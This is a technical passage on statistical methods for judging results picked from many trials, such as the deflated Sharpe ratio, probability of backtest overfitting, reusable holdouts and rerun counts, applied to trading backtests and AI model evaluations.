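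The Reality Check treats every configuration as if it could be as good as the baseline, so adding 100 configurations that have no chance of beating the baseline makes the test harder to pass. Peter Hansen's superior predictive ability test reduces the influence of configurations that are clearly worse than the baseline. It also divides each configuration's lead over the baseline by its standard error, so that one unusually noisy configuration doesn't set the threshold for the rest.

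Both tests evaluate only the top scorer. Romano and Wolf extend the Reality Check to find as many real improvements as possible. Their method accepts every configuration whose lead exceeds the first threshold, removes them, and resamples the rest to get a lower threshold. It repeats these steps until no more configurations pass. In the example, if 15 of the 20 configurations lead by more than 6 points, the threshold for the other five falls to about 5.1.

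Ranking every model requires far larger gaps. With the same 200 items and 50 models, a tester using Bonferroni would need a gap of about 9.4 points between two models to call one better. Resampling would lower this figure somewhat, but most leaderboards can still only sort models into broad groups.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio and its counterpart for accuracy

The methods so far need results for every item or day. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that needs the winner's returns but only the Sharpe ratios of the other trials. It compares the winning ratio with the best one expected by luck:

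SR₀ = √*V* × E[max]

Here *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, and E[max] is the expected best of *N* standard normal draws, from the formula used earlier for worthless strategies. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period rather than per year, *T* is the number of periods, and Z is the normal probability used before. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a normal distribution, which has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Strategies with frequent small gains and rare large losses have negative skewness, which lowers their DSR. Researchers usually require a DSR of at least 0.95.

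*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) describes an automated search that ran 102 trials on five years of daily share prices. The best strategy had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The best of 102 random draws is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the trials' ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, so luck alone would be expected to produce a best ratio of about 1.21. The winner exceeded this by 0.48, which over five years is about 1.07 standard errors (0.48 × √5) and gives a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 0.86. If this strategy had been the only trial, the threshold would have been zero and the DSR above 0.999.

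A similar calculation for accuracy subtracts the expected luck from the winner's lead over the average configuration:

deflated lead = (best score − average score) − spread of scores × E[max]

For example, 20 configurations might average 70% on a 200-item test, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between scores and a best score of 77%. The best of 20 trials is expected to beat the average by about 1.9 standard deviations through luck alone. That is 4.75 points here, which leaves a deflated lead of 2.25 points. If the configurations' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the luck that a score doesn't share with the others has a standard error of 1.6 points. The counterpart of the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is therefore Z(2.25/1.6), or 0.92, just short of 0.95. It needs no skewness or kurtosis term, because the items themselves determine the standard error.

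This version is cautious because the spread of 2.5 points includes real differences between the configurations as well as luck. Using only the 1.6 points due to luck lowers the subtraction to 3.1 points and leaves a lead of 3.9. The shrinkage formula from the discussion of published stock predictors gives a similar lead of about 4.1, so the smaller subtraction is better for estimating how good the winner is. The larger one is safer for deciding whether to announce a discovery, but it penalises a developer for trying a varied set of configurations.

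A positive deflated lead is weak evidence on its own, because even when all the configurations are equally good, the top score exceeds the expected maximum by luck more than 40% of the time.

### How many trials are 100 near-copies?

All these formulas depend on the number of trials, but trials can be almost identical. Suppose a developer tests ten prompts and nine trivial rewordings of each, and every rewording gives exactly the same answers as its original. The nominal count is 100, which gives an E[max] of 2.53, but the developer has had only ten chances to be lucky, which gives 1.57.

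The Kish formula, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), estimates the effective number of trials from ρ, the average correlation between two trials. In this example, each trial is identical to nine of the other 99 and, if the ten prompts are unrelated, uncorrelated with the rest. So ρ is 9/99, and the formula gives 100/(1 + 9), or 10. Another method uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. Here ten eigenvalues equal 10 and the other 90 are zero, so this method also gives 10.

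The two methods can disagree on real data. In a second study of automated strategy searches, *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) found that searches of roughly 100 trials had a Kish count of 10 to 32 and an eigenvalue count of 6 to 8. One possible reason is that positive and negative correlations cancel in the Kish average. Using effective counts would have lowered the threshold for the yearly Sharpe ratio by 0.19 to 0.36.

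The Kish formula fails when all the trials share the same luck to the same degree. For 20 configurations with a correlation of 0.75, it gives 1.3 effective trials, which would mean almost no selection effect. But in the earlier example, which used these numbers and 30 items, picking the best configuration added 8 points. Shared luck reduced the differences between the scores, but each of the 20 configurations still had its own separate luck. A tester who uses the observed spread of scores has already allowed for shared luck, and should reduce the number of trials only for groups of near-copies.

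Comparing answers is a better way to find copies than comparing settings. Two prompts with different wording may produce the same answers, while a small change to a tool can affect many of them. The MinervaScore, a commercial robustness grade described in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026), estimates its effective count from the strategies' settings, so it could miss copies whose settings differ.

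### The probability of backtest overfitting, step by step

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which the configuration that scores best on one half of the data scores below the median on the other half. For example, one could calculate PBO for an AI test that compares four configurations on 100 items, divided into four blocks of 25.

| Configuration | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
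|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 73 |
| B | 18 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 70 |
| C | 15 | 16 | 20 | 19 | 70 |
| D | 16 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 67 |

1. List every way to choose half the blocks. With four blocks there are six.
2. For each choice, add up the scores on the chosen blocks and find the winner.
3. Rank the winner on the other blocks, counting from the bottom, and divide by the number of configurations plus one. Last place out of four gives 1/5, and first place gives 4/5.
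4. Convert this relative rank ω to a logit, ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner falls below the median.
5. The PBO is the share of choices with a negative logit.

| Blocks used to pick | Winner | Winner's place on the other blocks | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 4th | −1.39 |
| 1 and 3 | A | 1st | 1.39 |
| 1 and 4 | A | 2nd | 0.41 |
| 2 and 3 | C | 3rd | −0.41 |
| 2 and 4 | A | 1st | 1.39 |
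| 3 and 4 | C | 4th | −1.39 |

The winner falls below the median in three of the six cases, so the PBO is 50%. Configuration A has the best total, but picking the top scorer on half of this test is no better than picking at random.

Six splits give only a crude estimate. Bailey and colleagues suggest 16 blocks, which allow 12,870 splits, and say that a customary rule would reject a strategy with a PBO above 5%. They keep each block's days in order to preserve patterns over time. AI test items usually have no such order, so a tester can assign them to blocks at random. Random assignment matters because if blocks 1 and 2 were algebra and blocks 3 and 4 geometry, the table could mean that A is better at algebra and C at geometry, and the PBO would be just as high even though luck played no part. The method also picks each winner using only half the items, so it probably overstates the risk when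 a tester uses all of them to pick.

A high PBO can be harmless. If all the configurations are equally good, it will be around 50%, and the developer loses nothing by picking any of them. A value close to 100% on random data suggests an error in the setup. The guide to an R package, *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, reports a PBO of 100% for 100 random strategies that were all adjusted to have the same average return. That adjustment creates the compensation effect described earlier.

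The procedure can't detect trials that are missing from the table. If the tester had deleted configuration C, the winner would fall below the median in only one split of six, and the PBO would drop from 50% to 17%. It also can't detect leakage that affects every block. If D had memorised all 100 answers, it would win every split and the PBO would be zero.

Even with a complete table and no leakage, the PBO measures only how the winner ranks against the other candidates. The 102-trial search had a PBO of 1%, but the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on later data. According to Gençay, the strategy had kept its rank among candidates that mostly lost money.

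### When every score influences the next attempt

The corrections above are easiest to apply when a developer lists the configurations first and tests them all at once. In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the Reality Check and the superior predictive ability test assume a known number of trials, and that this kind of search tends to obscure that number. A developer who runs only 20 trials may have ruled out hundreds of others because of earlier scores.

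One remedy is to limit what each score reveals about the held-back data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe a reusable holdout method called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to one set of data but can use the held-back set only through a program. If a model's scores on the two sets are close, the program returns the score on the open set, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-back data. If they are far apart, it returns the held-back score with random noise added. An analyst whose model scores 82% on the open set and 81% on the held-back set would see 82%. If the held-back score were 74%, the analyst might see 74.6%, a sign that the model has overfitted the open set.

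A benchmark maker could do the same by publishing half of a new test and keeping the other half on a server. The noise must be large enough to hide individual items but small enough to keep the score useful, which is only possible on a large test.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out the simpler competition rule mentioned earlier. A team's displayed score rises only when an entry beats its previous best by more than a fixed step. With a step of one point and a previous best of 71%, an entry that scores 71.6% is still shown as 71%, and one that scores 72.3% is shown as 72%. A team therefore can't build up a high score from a series of tiny, lucky gains. Blum and Hardt report that the rule withstood practical attacks and worked well on real entries from a Kaggle competition.

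Teams can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed to keep the error within ε grows in proportion to *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts. Ten accounts therefore need ten times as many items as one, and halving the error takes eight times as many. Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error within three percentage points would take about 37,000 items (1/0.03³) for a single account. This is a worst-case guarantee, and ordinary developers would overfit much less. But it gives no assurance for a contest of 30 problems, where the best protection is to test each model only once.

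### A ledger of every trial

A complete record of the search makes most of these corrections much easier to apply. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay built a system in which a language model designs trading strategies and a ledger automatically records every strategy it tests. The model can act only through a fixed set of tools, so it cannot run an unrecorded backtest.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for 453 large American companies, using prices from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 and a DSR of 0.86. From 2022 to 2025, it returned 4.7% in total, while holding all the shares returned 40.8%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, and its best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33.

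On a set of 39 exchange-traded funds, the system did certify two passive investments, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and an equal holding of all 39 funds. It certified them because the confidence intervals for their Sharpe ratios from 2017 to 2025 were above zero. It certified none of the active strategies.

The ledger can't record what the model had already learned. Ideas such as buying recent winners come from decades of research on American shares and are well known partly because of other people's trials. The same problem applies to a strategy that a person names in advance. The system counts the strategy as one trial and hardly deflates its result, although the strategy's designer may have chosen it after reading hundreds of backtests.

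Gençay suggests that the same approach would work for any AI system that searches for a solution and reports its best result, but does not test it outside finance. A coding agent, for example, could record every program it scored on the visible tests, and developers could take the number of programs into account when they judge the final one on hidden tests. Some benchmark operators already have the data to report a similar count. Arena's operators handle every private variant tested on their site, so they could publish the number of variants alongside each score, although this would miss versions that the developer tested only in-house.

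### Can a search enforce its own threshold?

Correcting the result only after a search ends may waste most of the effort. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay therefore applied the correction during the search. After each trial, the system recalculated the Sharpe ratio expected from luck, √*V* × E[max], and accepted a new strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeded both this threshold and the previous best.

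But adding mediocre trials to a search can lower such a threshold. Suppose the Sharpe ratios of 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.5. E[max] for 30 trials is about 2.07, so the threshold is 1.04. Adding 30 trials whose ratios equal the average raises E[max] to 2.35 but cuts the standard deviation to 0.35. The threshold drops to 0.82, which makes the best strategy easier to accept even though the number of trials has doubled.

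In a test on 12 recorded searches, adding 30 near-average trials lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for *V* reduced the drop to 0.05, and never letting the threshold decrease also helps. Replacing the number of trials with the effective number would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then lower both parts of the formula. The system therefore uses the full count during the search and calculates the effective number only afterwards.

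The accuracy formula has the same weakness if it uses the observed spread of scores. A developer could add prompts with average scores to the record until the best prompt passes. Using only the spread due to luck would prevent this, because that spread depends mainly on the test items and E[max] would still rise with every added prompt.

Of 37 searches with a threshold, 36 ended with nothing to certify. All 16 searches without a threshold reported a strategy. The confidence interval for every selected strategy's later Sharpe ratio included zero, even for the one that passed, which had a ratio of 0.58 and an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Three of the 37 searches stopped after eight or nine trials, at about a twelfth of the usual effort, because a rule ended the search once the threshold had stayed at or above the best ratio for three trials in a row.

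These results show that the system rarely approves a strategy, but not whether it would approve a good one. None of the searches contained a strategy known to be profitable, and the intervals were so wide that they could rule out only a large advantage.

### How strict should a correction be?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed requiring a *t*-statistic of 3.0 for new predictors of stock returns, instead of the usual 2.0 (recounted in Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*). Researchers had already tested hundreds of predictors. Under the Bonferroni correction, a threshold of 3.0 is enough for only about 19 tests, and 300 tests would need about 3.8.

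Stricter limits also reject more real findings. A real predictor with an expected *t*-statistic of 2.5 passes a limit of 2.0 about 69% of the time, a limit of 3.0 about 31% of the time, and a limit of 3.8 about 10% of the time. Whether a stricter limit is worth the lost findings depends on how many of the candidates are real, as a calculation with 1,000 independent candidates shows.

| Real predictors among 1,000 | Limit | Real ones accepted | Worthless ones accepted |
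|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 7 | 23 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 346 | 11 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 154 | 1 |

If only ten of the predictors are real, the stricter limit changes the findings from mostly false to mostly real. If half are real, it removes about ten false findings but also nearly 200 real ones. The evidence suggests that published stock predictors are closer to the second case, since most replicate even after a standard correction. Automated searches for new strategies seem closer to the first case, where few predictors are real.

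AI evaluation includes both situations. When a benchmark maker compares this year's models with last year's, most of the differences are real, and a severe correction would mainly hide progress. A developer who compares 20 rewordings of a prompt should expect most differences to be luck. Even then, the correction can hide a useful improvement if the test is small. In the earlier 200-item example, a prompt that is really 4 points better than the baseline would pass an uncorrected test 54% of the time but reach the Reality Check's threshold only 19% of the time. With 1,000 items, it would reach that threshold about 90% of the time.

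A failed test is weak evidence that an improvement isn't real. When Gençay repeated a shorter version of the search five times, the winning strategies all made money in later years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none had a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) above 0.29. The strategies may have been real discoveries, or they may have earned little more than the market, since holding the shares had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

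*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) argues that researchers should examine an acceptance rule's drawbacks as well as whether it works. Adding more tests to a rule may not improve it much. The MinervaScore combines the DSR, the PBO and three other tests. Santoni and colleagues report that, in simulated markets, it ranked a strategy with a real advantage above one without 98.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the DSR alone. In a test on real markets, which they had registered in advance, the score had almost no correlation with later results (0.013). They work for the company that sells the score, so they had no obvious reason to understate its value.

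### No correction repairs leakage

Gençay tested this by giving one strategy access to the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later one, and its DSR was 1.00. The corrections missed the leak because they only estimate how much of a result could be luck, and this result came from seeing future returns. Later data didn't expose the problem either, because the strategy could see the next day's returns there too.

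A ratio of 35 would make any investor suspicious, but an AI model with leaked answers may have an ordinary-looking score. In an earlier example, memorising a fifth of the answers raised a model's expected score from 70% to 76%. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, a baseline model that has memorised nothing scores 70%, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.75. The 6-point lead is then almost six standard errors, which would pass a Bonferroni correction even if thousands of models were compared.

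Testers therefore have to deal with leakage before they apply any correction, by removing exposed items and restricting what the model can look up. Gençay's system, for example, leaves features that reveal future prices out of the tools the language model can use, rather than relying on an instruction to ignore them.

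## How many reruns are needed before a result can be trusted?

The number depends on what the result is supposed to show. Nine runs per agent are typically enough to detect a two-point difference between two coding agents on a fixed set of 500 tasks. But no number of runs on 30 contest problems can show precisely how a model would do on 30 new ones, because rerunning the same problems provides no information about other problems.

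### What makes a score vary

Suppose a model attempts *N* items *R* times each, and its score is the share of all attempts that succeed. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of that score as

Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/*R*) / *N*

Each item has some probability *p* that the model solves it on a given attempt. Here σ_b² is the variance of *p* across items, which is large if the model always solves some items and never solves others. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is μ_w, the variance due to chance in a single attempt. An item that the model always or never solves contributes nothing to μ_w, and one that it solves half the time contributes 0.25, the maximum. More runs reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both.

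Two imaginary models that both average 60% show why reruns help in some cases and not in others. The first always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, so the variance between problems (σ_b²) is 0.24 and the average variance within a problem (μ_w) is zero. The second has a 60% chance of solving every problem, so σ_b² is zero and μ_w is 0.24. On 30 problems, a single run of either model has a standard error of 8.9 points. Running the test four times halves the second model's error but doesn't change the first's, because the first model gives the same results every time.

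Real models fall in between. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 99 programming problems, Zhou and colleagues estimate the variance between problems (σ_b²) at 0.188 and the average variance between runs on the same problem (μ_w) at 0.055. With these values, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points after one run and 4.5 after five, and it would be 4.4 even with infinitely many runs.

Those figures describe how well the score predicts GPT-4.1's results on new problems of the same kind. If the claim is only about these 99 problems, the choice of problems adds no error, and the variance is just μ_w/(*NR*). The standard error is then 2.3 points after one run and 1.0 after five, and it keeps shrinking towards zero with more runs.

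Sometimes the exact items in a test matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important open problems. But people who run post-cutoff tests usually want to know how a model would do on new items, so last month's contest is useful to them mainly as a sample of similar problems.

### Ten runs on the same 500 tasks

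In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much a coding agent's score varies between runs with the same settings. They tested three language models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model search files and run commands) and at two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public software projects, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

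The highest and lowest of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% with one scaffold, but its individual runs scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who ran it once before a change and once after could easily see a three-point gain even if the change had no effect.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation between runs. With one scaffold, Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most probable next word, but tiny rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied. On one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file for the relevant code and failed the task, while the other searched a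 whole directory and solved it.

Bjarnason and colleagues use these results to work out how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

*n* = 2 × [(*z*₁ + *z*₂) × σ/Δ]²

runs. Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The factor of 2 is there because both agents' scores are noisy.

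The median σ in the experiment was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain takes 2 × (2.80 × 1.5/2)², or 9 runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. If the developer makes 20 comparisons and uses a Bonferroni correction, the significance level falls to 0.25% and *z*₁ rises to 3.02. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes about 17 runs per agent instead of 9, and a 1-point gain takes 68 instead of 36.

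These numbers are for a test with 500 tasks. A single run is noisier on a smaller test. With 30 equally noisy tasks, σ would be about 6.1 points, and detecting a 2-point gain would take roughly 147 runs per agent. The total is about 4,400 attempts per agent in both cases. The formula also assumes that σ is known. A developer who has run each agent only once or twice has to take σ from earlier tests, because two runs are too few to estimate it well.

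Differences that look clear on average can be hard to see in single runs. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each of its configurations 30 times. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the best reasoning method beat its closest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two methods' average scores differ by about one standard deviation. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 15 runs of each method, according to the formula above.

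### Five runs on 99 recent problems

Zhou and colleagues studied how much repeated runs help predict results on new problems. On March 22, 2026, they collected the 100 newest free problems on the programming website LeetCode. Sixteen models wrote a solution to each problem five times with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge graded the solutions. The researchers dropped one problem because five requests to GPT-4.1 got no response.

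They compared the variance after one run with the variance after infinitely many:

Var(*R* = 1) / Var(*R* = ∞) = 1 + μ_w/σ_b²

With the more detailed prompt, the median ratio was 1.34 for the 14 models that had consistent settings. A confidence interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. The reduction would range from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

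Reruns helped so little because the models were consistent. On average, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed in all five for about 80% of the problems. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from which 99 problems happened to be in the test.

Zhou and colleagues then checked how much the ranking depended on the choice of problems. They resampled the 99 problems many times, as in the Reality Check, and ranked the models again after each draw. They could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models at the 95% level. The other three pairs were 7 to 8 points apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 86.7%, but it came first in only 57% of the draws. They didn't correct for making 15 comparisons, and a correction could only have left more pairs unresolved.

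### Five runs are not five times as many items

Five runs on 99 problems produce 495 answers, but they are not independent because there are five for each problem. For GPT-4.1, the correct 95% interval is 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the 99 problems in the test. Treating all 495 answers as independent gives an interval 8.6 points wide, which is too narrow for new problems and too wide for the tested ones.

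Pooling the runs gives an interval that is too narrow for new problems because repeated answers to the same problem are so similar. If GPT-4.1 always solves a certain problem, the second to fifth runs add no information about how it does on other problems. The correlation between two runs on the same problem is ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w), where σ_b² is the variance between problems and μ_w is the average variance within a problem. For GPT-4.1, ρ is 0.78. With *R* = 5 runs, pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (*R* − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.1, so the interval should be about twice as wide.

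For the 99 problems themselves, pooling instead overstates the uncertainty, because it counts differences in difficulty between problems as luck. Those differences would be the same if the model took the test again.

The simplest way to get an error bar for new items is to average each item's runs first and then calculate the standard error from the 99 averages. For a claim about the existing items, the tester should estimate μ_w from the variation between runs on each item and use μ_w/(*NR*).

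### Why does one study recommend reruns and the other doubt them?

The two studies are mainly about different questions. Nine runs can show that one agent is better than another on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of those tasks. Zhou and colleagues' 14% figure is about that wider uncertainty.

The tasks also differ, and an agent that takes dozens of steps has more chances to go wrong than a model that writes one short program. In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks with one scaffold, and its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variance from luck in the attempts, μ_w, was therefore about 0.015² × 500, or 0.11, which is about half of the total variance per task (0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23). By this rough calculation, unlimited reruns would narrow that agent's interval for new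 tasks by about 29%. For Devstral-2, a stronger model whose scores varied less, the figure is about 14%, the same as the median in the LeetCode study.

Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, and most of their problems were either easy or out of reach for a given model. Reruns help more with a wider mix of difficulty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works out the case where the probability of solving an item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In that case, unlimited reruns remove two thirds of the variance and narrow the interval by 42%, and four runs remove half of the variance.

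Reruns also matter more for comparing two models on the same test. The luck the models share cancels out, as it did for the 20 configurations that answered the same 30 questions, but the luck in each model's own answers does not. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, luck in the answers accounts for only about a fifth of the variance of either model's score on the LeetCode problems. But if the correlation between the two models' chances of solving each problem is 0.9, it accounts for 71% of the variance of the difference between their scores, and unlimited reruns would narrow the interval around that difference by 46%. At a correlation of 0.5, these figures fall to 33% and 18%.

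Wang measured these two kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeded item noise. The gap was especially large for closely related models. For example, two versions of a model, trained differently from the same checkpoint, differed by 1.7 standard errors on SWE-Bench-Verified with one answer per task. The difference rose to 3.5 standard errors when Wang averaged the answers from five consecutive checkpoints.

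But this doesn't make the LeetCode ranking reliable. Five runs had already removed 80% of the variance due to luck in the answers, and the scores of most neighbouring models were still too close to tell apart.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for reruns. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. A single run is just as noisy as before, but now all the noise comes from the choice of questions, and reruns can't reduce it. Wang found a similar shift in real data from CRUXEval, a programming test. Lowering the temperature can also change the ability being tested. DeepSWE-preview's average with one scaffold fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at temperature 0.

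### How many items does a comparison need?

Only the items on which two models disagree can show which one is better. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of McNemar's test (1947) to check whether a compressed version of a model is less accurate than the original. If the two models are equally good, each should be right on about half of the items on which they disagree.

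Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 200 items. If model A wins 24 of them and B wins 16, A leads by 4 percentage points. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better. A would need to win at least 27 of the 40, a lead of 7 points, to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level.

For planning, the useful result is that the difference between two equally good models' scores has a variance of *d*/*N*, where *d* is the share of items on which they disagree. The number of items needed to detect a difference of Δ is therefore about

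*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *d*/Δ²

If the models disagree on 20% of items, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% probability takes about 1,700 items (2.80² × 0.2/0.03²). That rate is typical for models that solve around 70% of items. Wang found that for many tests, the variance of the difference per item is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the models' accuracy. When *p* is 0.7, this is 0.21.

A tester who ignored the pairing and compared the two overall scores as if they came from separate tests would need about 3,700 items, more than twice as many. Benchmark makers therefore have a good reason to publish results for each item as well as the totals.

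The disagreement rate already includes random variation in the answers, so reruns can lower the requirement. The table's last column assumes that this variation accounts for half of the variance and that enough reruns remove it.

| Items | Detectable difference with one run (points) | Detectable difference with unlimited runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22.9 | 16.2 |
| 99 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| 162 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
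| 500 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 1,744 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

With 99 items and one run, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. An observed gap of 9 points would be statistically significant, but a true gap of 9 points would produce a significant result only about half the time. Zhou and colleagues could distinguish models that were 7 to 8 points apart partly because they averaged five runs.

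Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes fewer items, 969, and recommends that new tests have at least 1,000. He assumes a variance of 0.11 per item instead of 0.2, and no random variation in the answers between runs. In another example, with 198 items, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

The leading models in a table disagree less often, which makes small differences easier to detect. For two models that both solve about 91% of problems, Wang's rule gives a variance of 0.08. With that variance, one run on the 162 problems from MathArena's first seven contests would be enough to detect a difference of about 6 points. The top three models in the 2025 results were within one point of each other, and detecting a 1-point difference would take more than 6,000 problems.

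### Items that come in groups

The calculations so far treat items as unrelated, but many tests contain groups of similar ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this grouping with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates by changing details such as names and numbers. Across sets of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set contained ten versions each of ten templates.

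The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. For GSM-Symbolic, ρ was about 0.74, so with ten items per group the variance is 7.7 times as large. The 100 problems then give an estimate about as precise as 13 unrelated problems would. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the grouping, contained the model's true score only 51% of the time.

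Groups don't always matter this much. The tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified come from 12 software projects, but tasks from the same project are only slightly more alike than tasks from different projects, with a median ρ of 0.034. Qiu calculates that 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. By contrast, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one for a Claude model on DROP, a test that asks many questions about each passage of text.

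To get a correct standard error, Miller recommends adding up the deviations from the average score within each group before squaring them:

SE = √[Σ (sum of deviations in a group)²] / *N*

The standard error grows when the items in a group succeed and fail together, because their deviations add up instead of mostly canceling, as they would if the items were unrelated.

This method needs a fair number of groups. Qiu tested a related method, which resamples whole groups, on SWE-Bench-Verified. When the tasks came from only two projects, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. Ordinary intervals, widened using an estimate of ρ from earlier results, contained it 94% to 95% of the time. Results from as few as three earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new test.

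Items in post-cutoff tests tend to fall into related groups because they all come from a short period. For example, a set of 250 forecasting questions might contain 25 groups of ten, each about one country's economy. If ρ is 0.3 within each group, the 250 questions provide about as much information as 68 unrelated ones. Adding more questions about the same countries would help little, since even infinitely many would raise that number to only about 83.

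### Error bars on small tests

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is poor for small tests. In simulations with true accuracies from 0% to 100%, these intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on 100-item tests and less often on smaller ones.

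The failure is clearest for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 30 problems in a contest, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it solves 29, the interval runs from 90% to 103%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is just as easy to calculate. For a score *s* on *N* items with *z* = 1.96, its ends are

[*s* + *z*²/(2*N*) ± *z* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*N* + *z*²/(4*N*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

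The Wilson interval is 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30, and 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30. For a perfect score, a Bayesian interval that assumes beforehand that every accuracy is equally likely is nearly the same. The Wilson interval is meant for one run on unrelated items. For comparisons on the same items and for grouped items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, because they found that the normal approximation and resampling both gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

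Resampling can be reliable, though. In simulations with 99 problems and five runs, Zhou and colleagues found that the 95% intervals from their version contained the true average 94.9% to 95.6% of the time. The simulated models had average scores like those in their study, none close to 0% or 100%. The choice of method therefore matters most for tests with a few dozen items and for models that solve almost everything or almost nothing.

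A better interval shows more accurately how little a small test can establish, but it does not make the test more informative.

### Reporting the best run

Reruns reduce error only if the tester averages them. Publishing only the highest score inflates the result, as picking the best of many backtests does. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten is on average 2.3 points too high. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the best run of Qwen3-32B with one scaffold was 2.5 points above the average for that setup, more than the gains many papers report.

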